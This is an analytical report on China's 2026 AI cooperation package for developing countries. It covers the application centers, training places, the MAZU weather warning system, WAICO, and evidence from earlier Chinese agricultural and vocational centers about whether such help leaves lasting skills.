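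The paragraph on uses of AI comes closest to describing the centers. It proposes 跨国产业合作平台 (*kuàguó chǎnyè hézuò píngtái*), "cross-border platforms for industrial cooperation", which Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) translates as "international industrial cooperation platforms". The Nanning center would fit this description, but the phrase is broad enough to also cover a trade fair or a website that introduces buyers to sellers.

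The centers could still carry out much of the 2026 plan. The NDRC's outline for the Nanning center covers infrastructure, open-source platforms and training, and the plan has a paragraph related to each. The link between the centers and the plan is an inference from these similar tasks. The NDRC may have left the announcement of the centers to Xi, who repeated it at two summits that September.

The consultancy Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) connects the plan to a different institution, WAICO. It notes that the plan doesn't name WAICO but calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". This reading is plausible for standards and safety, where governments have to agree with one another. It is less convincing for computing and industrial platforms, which China already pursues through the NDRC, regional governments and companies, and can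 continue to pursue without WAICO.

Other documents came out at the same conference. The NDRC released ten case studies of Chinese cooperation on AI, its third such collection in three years. The Shanghai Municipal Government reported that the new collection covers more countries and more uses of AI than the earlier ones. MIIT guided the drafting of a separate plan on AI ethics, according to Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026), which reprints a report from a Chinese telecommunications newspaper. The two ministries that back rival centers for Southeast Asia therefore also helped produce separate international plans.

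### How much training is 5,000 places?

The 5,000 places over five years come to 1,000 a year. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has about 130 members besides China. If China divided the places equally among them, each country could send seven or eight people a year, or about 38 over the five years.

Xi did not say how China would divide the places among the countries. An equal division would give small countries more places per person. The countries have roughly five billion people in total, so a division by population would give one place a year for every five million. Bangladesh would get about 35, and Laos one or two.

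The promise is large compared with China's earlier courses on AI capacity. The third course in one series opened in Shanghai in October 2025 with 38 participants from 21 countries, according to Yao and colleagues. If the first two were about the same size, the series had reached little more than 100 people by then. China would need about 26 courses of that size every year, or one every two weeks, to fill 1,000 places. China Daily reported on June 1, before Xi spoke, that China had already launched more AI capacity-building programs since the start of 2026.

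China's 1,000 AI training places a year for the whole developing world are few compared with its general training for foreigners. At the 2024 summit with African leaders, Xi promised Africa alone 60,000 training places in all subjects over three years, or 20,000 a year.

The Chinese company Huawei has also agreed with Peru's government to train 20,000 young Peruvians, four times as many people as Xi promised to train worldwide, though Yao and colleagues don't say how long the courses last. In Colombia, the Tianjin University of Technology and other Chinese institutions are helping the education ministry teach teachers about AI, starting with 125 teachers and giving priority to remote areas.

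It is unclear what a "place" will consist of. Xi's Chinese phrase, 研修培训名额 (*yánxiū péixùn míng'é*), means places in study and training courses. He did not say how long the courses would be, whether people could take them online or whether participants would need a technical background. A place could therefore be in a two-week seminar for officials or a year of engineering classes.

Many participants might get training like the Shanghai course of October 2025, which was for government officials. It covered development, governance, ethics, industry and education, and included visits to companies and research institutions. Such a course could help a health ministry official judge a supplier's offer or draft rules for medical AI, but it would not teach the official the engineering needed to repair the system.

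Some of the 5,000 people might study at the centers, since the ASEAN and BRICS centers both have training among their tasks. If the Nanning center taught 500 people from Southeast Asia, China could count them toward both the training places and the center's own results. Anyone adding up the package's results would need to check for such double counting.

### What is MAZU, and where does it run?

MAZU stands for "Multihazard Alert, Zero Gap, Universal". Mazu is also a Chinese sea goddess whom sailors and fishing communities have traditionally asked for protection. China's national weather service, the China Meteorological Administration, offers the system as the country's contribution to Early Warnings for All, a UN initiative to warn everyone of dangerous weather.

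The system combines satellite data, AI algorithms and cloud platforms, which let weather services run software over the internet rather than on their own computers. It produces warnings tailored to each country, according to CGTN's *China deepens weather cooperation with Arab states via key initiatives*. Much of the satellite data comes from China's Fengyun weather satellites, whose data platform also serves 17 Arab countries.

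Wang describes the system at work in Djibouti, on the Horn of Africa. Dockworkers at the Doraleh port receive text messages and see alerts on electronic boards up to 24 hours before extreme weather arrives. A day's notice gives a port time to secure its cranes and move people to safety. The account comes from Chinese state media, is based on one dockworker's experience, and includes no figures for missed storms or false alarms.

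Yao and colleagues report that by April 2026 the Chinese weather service had installed MAZU in seven countries, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands, and that more than 40 countries were using it through the cloud. The service also supplied data products to 153 countries and regions and had trained people from 89. These larger numbers include much more limited help. For example, a forecaster who downloads a Chinese satellite image is using a data product but may have no access to MAZU.

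Whether 30 countries is an ambitious target depends on what counts. If countries connected through the cloud count, China had passed 30 before Xi made the promise. He probably meant installations, because he used the term 落地应用 (*luòdì yìngyòng*), roughly "put into use on the ground". Yao and colleagues use 落地 for the seven countries but not for the 40 that connect through the cloud. If the seven count toward the total, China needs 23 more, or between four and five a year. If Xi meant 30 additional countries, it needs six a year.

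Fudan University reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology, named MAZU in Shanghai as an example of a project that could soon bring results for people and deserved priority. The university's report cites no independent test of the system's accuracy.

The MAZU system can also reach countries that the centers may miss. The Solomon Islands, like all the Pacific island states, belong to none of the six groupings, but their weather service can use MAZU without waiting for China to decide whether to open a center to non-members.

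How much AI capacity MAZU builds depends on how a country uses it. A weather service that only receives warnings through a Chinese cloud platform gets valuable information but learns little about producing it, and it could lose the warnings if the connection or the agreement ended. Jordan has a more active role, because its weather service is developing the country's version of MAZU jointly with China's weather service. Egypt is working with China on AI weather models, which could give Egyptian forecasters experience in building them.

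### Has WAICO started work?

WAICO was still being set up in November 2026, and its founding agreement had probably not taken effect. Signing a treaty usually shows only that a government intends to join. The government must then ratify it, often with its parliament's approval, and the treaty takes effect once enough countries have ratified it.

The 29 governments had only agreed to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, but some headlines in July reported it as already founded. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) and Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) both appeared within a day of the signing.

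China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature's Standing Committee approved it on November 6, Xinhua reported. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of advancing preparations and getting WAICO running, according to Yicai. He did not say how many ratifications the agreement needs. An organization with 38 founding members would normally require several, so China's alone was probably not enough.

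Formally, WAICO will be an independent organization that promotes international cooperation on AI and global AI governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its members also commit to the purposes of the UN Charter.

WAICO stands outside the UN system. Guterres called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, Xinhua reported, but that initiative supported a governance body within the UN framework. The UN has since created its own scientific panel on AI and a regular intergovernmental dialogue, which held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. A developing country that wants a say on AI rules may therefore have to send diplomats to both WAICO and the UN dialogue.

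There is no public sign that WAICO has authority over the centers. The provisions that Xinhua reported set out general aims but give WAICO no power to run, fund or inspect the centers. The Chinese government could open a center whether or not WAICO's agreement was in force.

WAICO could become involved later. Guo said in November that it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for countries of the Global South, which is also the centers' stated purpose. WAICO might, for example, collect requests from its members and pass them to the centers, or send officials there for training.

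Membership would be an obstacle to closer ties between the centers and WAICO. Only 34 of the 120 countries in the six groupings had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July. If WAICO ran the African center for its members alone, Nigeria and Egypt would be left out unless they joined. If it opened the center to every country in the African Union, most of the countries served would not be WAICO members.

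### Who does what?

The evidence for the division of labor is much better for some parts of the package than for others.

| Part of the package | Main task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 training places | Teach individuals | Stated in Xi's speech |
| MAZU | Warn people of dangerous weather | Stated by Xi and the Chinese weather service |
| WAICO | Bring governments together on AI cooperation and rules | Stated in its founding agreement, as Xinhua reports it |
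| Application cooperation centers | Match needs with suppliers | Inferred from the Nanning center |

Zambia, which belongs to the African Union and signed the WAICO agreement, could in theory use all four. Suppose its weather service wanted to warn farmers about floods. One of its forecasters could take a training course in China. MAZU could supply the warnings, and a center for Africa could find a company to turn them into voice messages in Bemba, a widely spoken Zambian language. Zambian diplomats could discuss standards for such systems at WAICO.

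Chinese officials have not described this arrangement, and no agency appears to be responsible for making the parts work together. The weather service runs MAZU, the Foreign Ministry handles the WAICO agreement, and the NDRC backs the Nanning center and the plan for the SCO. The forecaster's course may be unrelated to the system that Zambia later received.

The centers' task is also the least certain because the existing centers do different work. The Nanning center matches buyers with sellers, while the BRICS center in Shanghai has mainly helped companies enter foreign markets. A third type may be developing at the joint center that Guangxi and Laos agreed on in February 2025. Yao and colleagues attribute to it a project more ambitious than any reported from Nanning.

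That project is LaoAI, a national language model trained on Lao text and released in September 2025. The joint center is also working on computing infrastructure and a base in Laos for developing further models. This suggests the center had begun work within seven months of the agreement, at least as an organization, though the report doesn't describe a building or give staff numbers. It also doesn't say how much of the model Lao engineers built or how many people use it.

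A center like the one in Laos does much more than introduce a ministry to a supplier. If Lao engineers can retrain the model and correct its mistakes, the country gains some of the AI capacity that Xi said he wanted to advance. But the Laos center serves one country, whose government agreed to it directly with Guangxi. A center for all 55 members of the African Union could not easily build a national model for each. It would probably have to choose a few countries or limit itself to matching ministries with suppliers, training people and providing shared tools.

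## Do centers of this kind leave lasting skills behind?

Some do, but the evidence is mixed, and the longest record comes from farming rather than AI. An Ethiopian lecturer who took a course in Beijing in April 2026 was teaching the material at his own university within weeks, though it is too early to know whether the teaching will last. By 2020, at least 11 of China's 27 agricultural centers in Africa had been running as businesses for five years or more, but having to make money often drew them away from what local people needed.

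### What developing countries lack

High-income countries have 17% of the world's people but produce most AI models and receive most of the venture capital. They account for 86% of AI start-ups and 77% of the capacity in co-location data centers, which rent space to outside customers, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025).

These figures understate the gap for most of the countries Xi's centers would serve, because the World Bank counts China as a middle-income country. China alone produced 13% of notable models, nearly all of those from outside rich countries. Without China and India, low- and middle-income countries have 48% of the world's people, 4% of AI start-ups and less than 1% of notable models.

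Skills are scarce too. In 2023 fewer than 5% of people in low-income countries had basic digital skills, compared with 66% in high-income countries. Many skilled people also emigrate. In Nigeria and Bangladesh, for example, three to four times as many skilled people leave as arrive, so these countries can lose graduates even when a course succeeds.

The World Bank doesn't think most developing countries need to build large AI models from scratch. They can adapt open-source ones to their own languages and needs. That is an argument for centers that work on applications, provided that local people learn to adapt the models themselves.

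Adapting a model is harder in Africa because there is little material to work with. Robert Tama Lisinge, the UN official who said only 2% of African data is stored locally, also told Xinhua that less than 1% of internet content is in indigenous African languages. He said African countries want to do more than use AI applications.

Computing power and electricity are also in short supply. A correspondent in Nairobi for Reference News, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote in October 2026 that only 5% of Africans working in AI could get the computing power they needed, and that about three-quarters of companies in sub-Saharan Africa had power cuts. Renting computers abroad over the internet avoids power cuts at the data center, but Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2026), who track computing facilities across Africa, point to incompatible payment systems, unstable exchange rates and strict data laws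 that hinder work between African countries.

### Eleven lecturers in Beijing

The AI Compute Faculty Development Initiative has a similar purpose to Xi's centers, though it is not one of them, and it has already produced some teaching in Africa. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, runs it with Peking University and the African Scientific, Research and Innovation Council (ASRIC), an African Union body. It aims to train university lecturers who will then start courses at home. KNUST's *AI Compute Faculty Development Initiative*, a notice to staff at a Ghanaian university, calls them "seed teachers".

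The first course drew applications from 131 lecturers at 82 universities in 24 countries, according to *WAIC 2026｜全球机构共同推动人工智能开放计算“众智”合作，打造全球 AI 普惠算力生态底座* (2026) on 环球网, a Chinese state-run news site. Eleven attended, from April 15 to 30, 2026. They came from ten African countries, according to ASRIC and the organizers' publicity in 中华网's *30多国高校教师齐聚 智源研究院众智FlagOS全球AI开放计算师资发展计划第二期开班* (2026). 环球网 reports eleven countries, perhaps confusing the number of countries with the number of lecturers.

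In Beijing the lecturers studied how processors work, how compilers turn program code into efficient instructions for a chip, and how to split the training of one AI model among many chips. They practiced on FlagOS, BAAI's open-source software for running AI on chips from different manufacturers. BAAI says FlagOS supports more than 30 AI chips from over 20 companies. The course was much more technical than the Shanghai seminar for government officials in October 2025. Someone who has mastered this material can help run a university's computers.

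Kedir Yassin Hussen, one of the lecturers, teaches at the University of Gondar in Ethiopia. In May he spent six days in a computer laboratory there, using the Beijing curriculum to teach colleagues and students, according to China Economic Net, which cites the FlagOS project. Teaching colleagues was useful because they could continue the teaching if Kedir left.

His classes ran on computing power that FlagOS supplied, so Gondar could hold them without buying its own AI servers. FlagOS gathers idle computing power in China and lends it to African universities over the internet. China's small and medium-sized computing centers use only 10% to 15% of their capacity, according to a 2025 government plan that 环球网 cites. But borrowing this capacity is less secure than having computers in Gondar, because the university might have to find and pay for a replacement if Chinese companies began to need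 the machines or BAAI changed its priorities.

The reports don't cover how many people attended Kedir's classes, what they could do afterwards or whether Gondar has made the course part of a degree. Khaled Ghedira, ASRIC's vice-chair, said in July that several of the lecturers had begun teaching since returning, and 环球网 reported that courses were under way in several African countries.

Training lecturers could make a small program reach many people. If each of the eleven lecturers taught 40 students a year, 440 students would learn the material every year without anyone else traveling to China. Some of Xi's 5,000 training places would reach more people if China gave them to lecturers. But if each lecturer taught the course only once, the total would stay at 440.

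### What the course left unsolved

Speakers at the July conference in Shanghai described problems that a two-week course can't solve. Fitsum Assamnew Andargie leads an AI laboratory at Addis Ababa University. His students started out on laptops and Google Colab, an online service for running code. When the laboratory let them use its own servers, demand rose quickly, and the laboratory needed people and procedures to share out computing time, which a donor who pays only for the machines would not provide.

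Fitsum also said that researchers spent more time on experiments than on turning results into services for other people. For instance, a student might train a model to recognize diseased coffee leaves, but nobody would build the phone app, test it with farmers or answer their calls. An application center could help turn such models into services, whereas FlagOS courses concentrate on the underlying computing.

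Ghedira said that for the training to continue after the lecturers go home, African institutions would need to take ownership of it and have long-term partners. China Economic Net reported that BAAI had by then signed agreements with some African universities and was preparing more, but it did not give the terms.

The second course, from October 12 to 25, was much larger. It had nearly 50 lecturers from more than 30 countries, over 20 of them from Africa, and was supported by the United Nations Development Programme. ASRIC had originally advertised 15 African places, according to Science Africa's *Call for application in artificial intelligence capacity development*. The organizers promised to keep providing computing power and an online laboratory after the course, but 中华网 doesn't say how much or for how long. The lecturers would need to know this to plan a degree course, since students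 may still need the machines three years after enrolling.

African universities have other partners. The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS) is training lecturers at 30 universities in Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa to teach eight AI courses, with money from Google's charitable arm, according to AIMS's *AI Research Foundations for Higher Education*. The program includes Nigeria, which had no universities in the first Beijing course.

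Britain and Canada are funding a program that includes a cluster of AI computers at an African university. Researchers from across the continent will be able to use the cluster to train and test AI systems, according to the University of Cape Town's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026). Local technicians can gain experience by maintaining it, but the university will have to pay for power and replacement parts when the grant ends.

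### What happened to the agricultural centers?

China has built agricultural technology demonstration centers across Africa since the 2000s. At a typical center, Chinese specialists grow crops on a trial farm and teach their methods to local farmers and officials. China's commerce ministry paid for the first phase, according to *How is China reshaping African agriculture*, an article in Spore, a magazine on farming in developing countries. After that, the Chinese company or institute running the center was supposed to cover its costs through business, such as selling seed or vegetables.

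The consultancy Development Reimagined looked at all 27 centers in 2020. *African Food Security and China's Agricultural Technology Demonstration Centers* (Shinn, 2020) describes the results as mixed. A few centers had failed, but at least 11 had operated commercially for five years or more, and some of the others may have been too new to have done so.

So a Chinese center can outlast its start-up money. But the consultancy also found that commercial pressure often limited the centers, because they based decisions on profit rather than need. A center that depends on vegetable sales in the capital has little reason to spend a week with poor farmers who can't pay, so it might stay open for years but stop teaching the people it was meant for.

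*South-South cooperation and food security* (2024), a statistical study, gives a more favorable picture. It used figures for each crop in each African country from 2000 to 2018. Its method, called triple differences, compares harvests before and after a center opened, in countries with and without one, and for different crops within the same country. The comparison between crops helps to rule out causes such as good weather, which would probably have raised other harvests too.

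They found that the centers increased crop production and made countries less dependent on trade. The effects were stronger for centers run by state-owned companies. This fits the consultancy's finding, because state-owned companies may be under less pressure to make a quick profit. But they might also have had more money or better sites.

Research on the centers, led by Jingbo Cui, an economist at Duke Kunshan University in China, also found lower food prices. Cui called the centers "a long-term aid solution", according to the university's website. Larger harvests and lower prices matter to people whatever their cause, but they are weaker evidence of lasting skills because they don't show whether local staff could have kept up the improvement after the Chinese specialists left.

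*Science, technology, and the politics of knowledge* (2016) used case studies from Tanzania, Ethiopia, Zimbabwe and Mozambique to examine the centers' daily work, and found that they operated differently from how officials had designed them. A discussion paper from IIED, a London research institute on environment and development, gives one likely reason. Farming methods that had worked well in China did not always bring the same benefits in Africa, and success often depended on how resourceful the staff at the centers were. If skills depend on one expert, they can easily be lost when that person's contract ends.

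Other countries' projects face this problem too. *A review of agricultural technology transfer in Africa* compares the Chinese center in Tanzania with two Japanese projects in East Africa. It finds that both countries' technology could raise farmers' output, but that technical cooperation in Africa has often struggled to last and to respond to local demand.

All of this evidence has gaps. *Rethinking the Political Economy of Chinese-African Agricultural Cooperation* (Pepa, 2020) reviewed the literature on the centers and found major limitations. Reliable data on Chinese aid and investment were also hard to find for the Spore article. The AI centers will be easier to study if China and its partners publish budgets, contracts and staff lists from the beginning.

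### Luban Workshops and the China-Arab center

Luban Workshops, named after the ancient Chinese carpenter and inventor Lu Ban, teach trades such as railway maintenance and robotics. A Chinese vocational college, often from the city of Tianjin, equips a workshop inside a college abroad and trains the teachers there. The first workshop opened in Thailand in 2016, and the first in Africa opened in Djibouti in 2019.

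Many aid projects struggle to continue after the foreign staff leave. This design solves that problem because the host college already has students, a timetable and salaried teachers. Keeping the equipment running is harder. If an industrial robot breaks after the warranty ends, the college needs spare parts and somebody who can fit them, or students will go back to learning from textbooks. As well as counting enrollments, a useful evaluation of a workshop would check whether its machines still work and whether graduates have found jobs that use their training.

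The China-Arab technology transfer center in Yinchuan is closer to the Nanning model. Most of the figures for its work come from the city's China-Arab States Expo. Sun, writing in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that between 2015 and 2025 the expo presented more than 1,300 technologies, helped bring about 109 cooperation agreements and held 24 international training sessions for over 1,000 people. That is about 42 people per session and 100 a year, for a group of 22 countries.

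These numbers are respectable for a trade fair, but they all measure what the organizers did. An agreement to supply an irrigation system in Jordan counts the same whether the system still works or broke down in its first summer. The Nanning center's totals of signed projects have the same weakness.

### What would count as lasting capacity?

A center builds AI capacity if people in the partner country can do more for themselves after its help ends. The table lists five ways to check this, each paired with a figure that organizers often publish instead.

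| Sign of lasting capacity | What to check | What organizers often count |
|---|---|---|
| Services still run | How many of all delivered systems are in regular use two years after outside funding ended | Systems delivered |
| Local staff are in charge | Whether they have repaired or retrained a system without outside help | People trained |
| Teaching continues | Whether local teachers have repeated and updated the course | Certificates awarded |
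| Users can change supplier | Whether they hold their own data and can move to another company's model or computers | Agreements signed |
| Local money covers the costs | What share of power, repairs and salaries is in a local budget | Value of the project |

The two years should start when the outside money stops, because almost any system will run while its supplier is paying for the servers and sending engineers. The count should also include systems that failed. Otherwise, a center could get a perfect score by listing only its successes.

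UNESCO, the UN's education agency, and the Chinese company Codemao have taught coding and AI to teachers in Africa and Asia since 2021. Xinhua's *UNESCO, Chinese firm partner to accelerate AI education in Africa* (2026) reports that more than 200 teachers completed the first course and over 1,200 Kenyan students have received training. Figures like these are the usual ones for training programs, but they are little evidence of whether skills last. One Kenyan teacher, Augustine Nzuki, had taught robotics only in theory until he operated a drone in Shenzhen in July 2026. He plans to visit 20 neighboring schools to pass on what he learned.

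Nzuki's plan is promising, and the coding clubs the program has set up in Kenyan schools may help it last. But finding out how many of the 200 teachers still teach coding, and whether their schools have computers for it, would be more informative than another total of people trained. The teachers finished their course at least four years ago, so enough time has passed to check.

Some African developers already know how to change AI suppliers, and they learned without a Chinese center. Ernest Mwebaze, a technologist in Uganda and former Google researcher, tested Chinese and American models before building Sunflower, a system that gives farmers weather reports and advice. He chose Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba, because it was cheaper, handled Ugandan languages better and was easier to adapt, according to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local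 solutions* (2026). Sunflower now supports more than 30 Ugandan languages.

In Kenya, Sentai Simons adapted a Chinese open model to search about one million legal files. He told Xinhua that this cost roughly $25,000 and that a commercial service such as Anthropic's Claude would have cost more than $1 million. Curacel, a Nigerian insurance technology company, uses Chinese models alongside Western ones.

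A Chinese state agency selected these success stories, so they can't show how common such projects are. But they illustrate why open models help, since anyone who has downloaded one can keep using that copy even if its developer raises prices or closes its online service. Mwebaze could also compare Qwen with its competitors because he had the skills and the test data. A ministry without such staff would have to rely on the supplier's sales presentation.

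An application center could teach officials to make these comparisons, but only if it let them test American, European and local products as well as Chinese ones. That would be awkward for a center that also exists to find customers for Chinese companies. The FlagOS course gives lecturers some independence from any single supplier, because they learn to run AI on different makers' chips.

### How far do the older cases apply to AI?

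The commercial lesson from farming probably applies best, because the Nanning center also relies on companies that hope to make a profit. They are likely to go where customers can pay. The owner of a large banana plantation in Laos can buy sensors and software, but a village clinic that needs a medical system in Khmu, a minority language there, probably can't afford one, even if its need is greater.

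The finding about local conditions also applies to AI, though the relevant conditions are languages and records rather than soil and rainfall. A model trained on Chinese hospital data may perform worse in Ethiopia because patients have different diseases, doctors write notes differently and clinics have older scanners. Somebody has to test and correct the model there, and do so again whenever the hospital changes its equipment.

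AI spreads more easily than farming technology. An engineer in Kampala can download an improved model in an afternoon and share it with every district office in Uganda, whereas a better rice variety needs seed, land and at least one growing season. AI centers might therefore reach more people than farming centers for the same money.

AI skills also go out of date faster than farming skills. A farmer who learned to space rice plants in 2012 can still use that skill, but an engineer's skill with one AI system may lose much of its value within two years. The older skills in the Beijing course, such as dividing work among processors, should last longer than instructions for a particular product. An AI center would still have to keep retraining people, so a single generous grant for buildings and first courses would achieve less than it did in farming.

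An online service like MAZU's cloud warnings may stop when Chinese funding ends, whereas a demonstration farm still has its land and trees. Even a country that pays for the service itself could lose it if the local currency fell and made the monthly bill unaffordable. Before relying on such a system, a health ministry could ask for a copy of the model and its data, and test the copy by running it on its own machines for a week.

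Measuring results will also be harder. The harvest study could draw on nearly two decades of national crop figures, but few governments keep comparable records of how well their clinics or tax offices use AI, so a center would need to record how a service performed before its project began. In Laos, the power company could record how many line faults its inspectors found by hand, how many they missed and how long the work took. It could take the same measurements again two years after the Chinese engineers left.

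## Why is China offering the centers, and what do critics and partners say?

Beijing presents the centers as development aid, but the two most visibly active ones, in Nanning and Shanghai, mainly help Chinese companies find business abroad. Some analysts think China also wants to influence AI rules and counter US technology controls. Partner governments have said very little about the centers themselves. They want to take part in building AI, and many deal with both China and the United States.

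### Development aid

Xi said in Shanghai that helping the Global South build AI capacity would prevent "new historical injustice". Song Yang, an economist at Renmin University in Beijing, told the state-run Global Times that the package would let developing countries share the gains from AI (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*). Luigi Gambardella, who heads the Brussels-based association ChinaEU, told the same reporters that AI should be a bridge between countries.

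Some of the existing work fits this explanation. Laos has fewer than eight million people, so a language model trained on Lao text is unlikely to earn a Chinese company much money. The choice of countries fits less well, because a list based on need would have put Bangladesh and the Pacific islands before Singapore and Qatar. Aid programs also normally have a budget, and Xi didn't give one.

### Customers for Chinese companies

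The European consultancy Sinolytics argues in *South-South cooperation* that developing countries offer Chinese companies major commercial opportunities and are generally more open to them than Europe and the United States are. Xu Li, who runs the Shanghai AI company SenseTime, told Global Times after Xi's speech that he wanted to bring more of the company's technologies and products to more countries.

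This explanation fits the existing centers best. The Nanning center gives Chinese companies a showroom and publishes lists of what ASEAN customers need, and Guangxi's officials proposed it partly to help the region's economy grow. The BRICS center's main product is an adviser for companies entering foreign markets.

Help with a commercial motive can still be useful. If a Lao power company gets a system that finds broken insulators, it benefits even though the seller makes a profit. The aims of selling and helping conflict when a country would be better served by a competitor's product or by no AI at all.

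### Influence over rules and standards

IntelliNews described Xi's speech as an attempt to present China as an alternative rule-setter for AI. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, says China promotes its approach to governing AI at the UN, in the Group of 77 and in BRICS, partly to undermine Western ones. The six groupings would be useful allies, since their members other than China hold 118 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly.

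China's central idea in these debates is "digital sovereignty". In a July 2026 paper submitted to a new UN body on digital security, China said that every country may choose its own path in developing the technology, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. The idea appeals to governments that want their own data centers and language models, and to those that want to censor the internet without foreign criticism.

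Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of the AI supply chain partnership Pax Silica, prefers "innovation sovereignty" to digital sovereignty. He argued that digital sovereignty leads countries to duplicate one another's investments (Brussels Report, 2026).

Little evidence suggests that China is offering the centers to win votes at the UN. It has not publicly tied access to a country's position there, and it already had broad support before any of the centers opened. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity by consensus.

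Influence over technical standards is more plausible. If Cambodian universities follow Guangxi's standards for language data when they build collections of Khmer text, Chinese companies that already use those standards will have a head start. But there is no sign yet that ASEAN governments have adopted the standards.

### An answer to Washington

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica with six partners: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The partnership covers critical minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and 25 participants had signed its declaration by August 2026, according to the Washington technology policy institute ITIF (2026).

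George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, called WAICO China's answer to Pax Silica (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). He also said China saw a chance to look like the steadier partner because of uncertainty over US export controls on Claude, the American company Anthropic's AI model (Nikkei Asia, 2026, *Xi dabbles in “AI diplomacy” at Shanghai forum with Thai, Cambodian PMs*). The US government had suspended access to Anthropic's most advanced models weeks before the conference.

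Chinese state media use stronger language than Xi did. They accuse Washington of building an "AI Iron Curtain", according to *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, an analysis by Lim and Wen (2026) for Singapore's Straits Times. The day before the speech, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster wrote that China wanted to explore "another order" built on open-source AI.

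Pax Silica can't have prompted the first centers. When the partnership began, the BRICS center had opened 11 months earlier, and China had already started the Nanning center and published its plan for the SCO. Competition with Washington may better explain why Xi extended the idea to six groupings in 2026 and announced it himself.

China's strength in downloadable AI models may also help explain why the centers concentrate on applications. The economist Alicia García-Herrero argues in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) that governments can count and stop chips but can't recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it. China is short of the most advanced chips but has some of the best models that anyone can download, so a center that helps people use those models builds on what China already does well.

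### What partner governments want

None of the partners quoted below was speaking about the centers. Their remarks show what they want from China and from AI in general.

Kazakhstan's President Tokayev called the founding of WAICO a decision of historic significance, China Daily reported. Three weeks earlier, his minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, had signed the US-led statement on AI opportunity in Washington, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. Kazakhstan joined both initiatives because it needs technology from both powers and a say in the rules, Assel Bitabar writes in *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary for RUSI, a London defense institute.

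**Cambodia and Thailand.** Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, said his country saw AI as a bridge for cooperation rather than a source of rivalry, and wanted an open, "multi-aligned" system. Thailand's Anutin Charnvirakul warned that technological progress "does not automatically become human progress". Both were guests of the Chinese government, so their praise for it was expected. Hun Manet's call for a system open to every political camp is more informative, because Cambodia is one of China's closest partners in the region.

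UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the governance of AI could not be left to a handful of countries or companies, a remark that could apply to China as well as to the United States. He also said China had an essential role in making the technology more inclusive.

Sierra Leone's information minister, Chernor Abduli Bah, told a media forum in Beijing in August that his country wanted not only to benefit from Chinese technology but also "to be part of the process of creating AI models", according to Xinhua's *AI drives China-Africa media collaboration* (2026). A center that only introduced buyers to sellers would be unlikely to give Sierra Leone that role. At the same forum, Nomsa Chabeli, head of South Africa's public broadcaster, welcomed AI's help with translation but warned of its dangers in the media.

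Three Brazilian ministries said in a joint statement that WAICO would narrow gaps in access to AI and let members do scientific work together, including on open-source systems, IntelliNews reported. Brazil therefore seems to want joint research as well as products.

**Arab states.** The United Arab Emirates signed the US-led statement too, and said that signing showed its commitment to a "trusted and inclusive global AI ecosystem" (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*). The UAE's weather service is also planning a joint satellite data center with its Chinese counterpart.

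A technologist from Uzbekistan and a UN official told Global Times that China's open models and public-service systems gave developing countries more "accessible, affordable and applicable" choices (Feng and Zhang, 2026, *WAIC highlights China's practical AI solutions, growing role in Global South cooperation*). Lim and Wen, writing from a Southeast Asian point of view, are more wary, noting that whichever power supplies the technology will gain leverage over the countries that come to depend on it.

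### Can they keep dealing with both sides?

Some countries already work with both the United States and China. Chile, for instance, is one of twelve countries from the six groupings that have joined Pax Silica, and it also has several Huawei data centers.

The US State Department drafted a letter telling the 35 countries that signed the AI opportunity statement to "choose deliberately", according to bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026), which cites Reuters. The draft says that countries in Pax Silica can't take part in other initiatives whose requirements conflict with it, and adds that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The department had not sent the letter by August 18.

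The draft does not name China, define a conflict or set a deadline. Attending a course in Nanning would probably not count as a conflict, because the center is not known to impose obligations on the countries that use it. Kazakhstan's membership of WAICO is more likely to count. But the United States wants Kazakhstan's minerals for its chip supply chains, so expelling Kazakhstan would defeat part of the purpose of Pax Silica.

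Washington's main leverage is its control over advanced chips, which data centers have to replace every few years. bne IntelliNews noted that the Emirati company G42 removed its Huawei equipment as it moved closer to the United States. So a government may be free to join both Chinese and American organizations even if its largest AI company has to choose between the two countries.

Other suppliers give these countries more choice. India and the Gulf states are expanding their own technology offers to developing countries, according to *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS.

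### Would partners come to depend on Chinese suppliers?

CSIS's *An Open Door* warns that developing countries risk "digital colonialism" if they can't adapt AI models to their own needs. The Economist has called China's open-source AI a "trap", according to Ma and Zhang. Song, the economist in Beijing, replied that China develops AI for the good of people, but that doesn't address the charge.

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so users can keep their own copy. Most leading American models are closed, and customers lose access if the developer or the US government cuts it off. An article in South Africa's Mail & Guardian presents Chinese open models as a way to avoid relying on closed models from one country.

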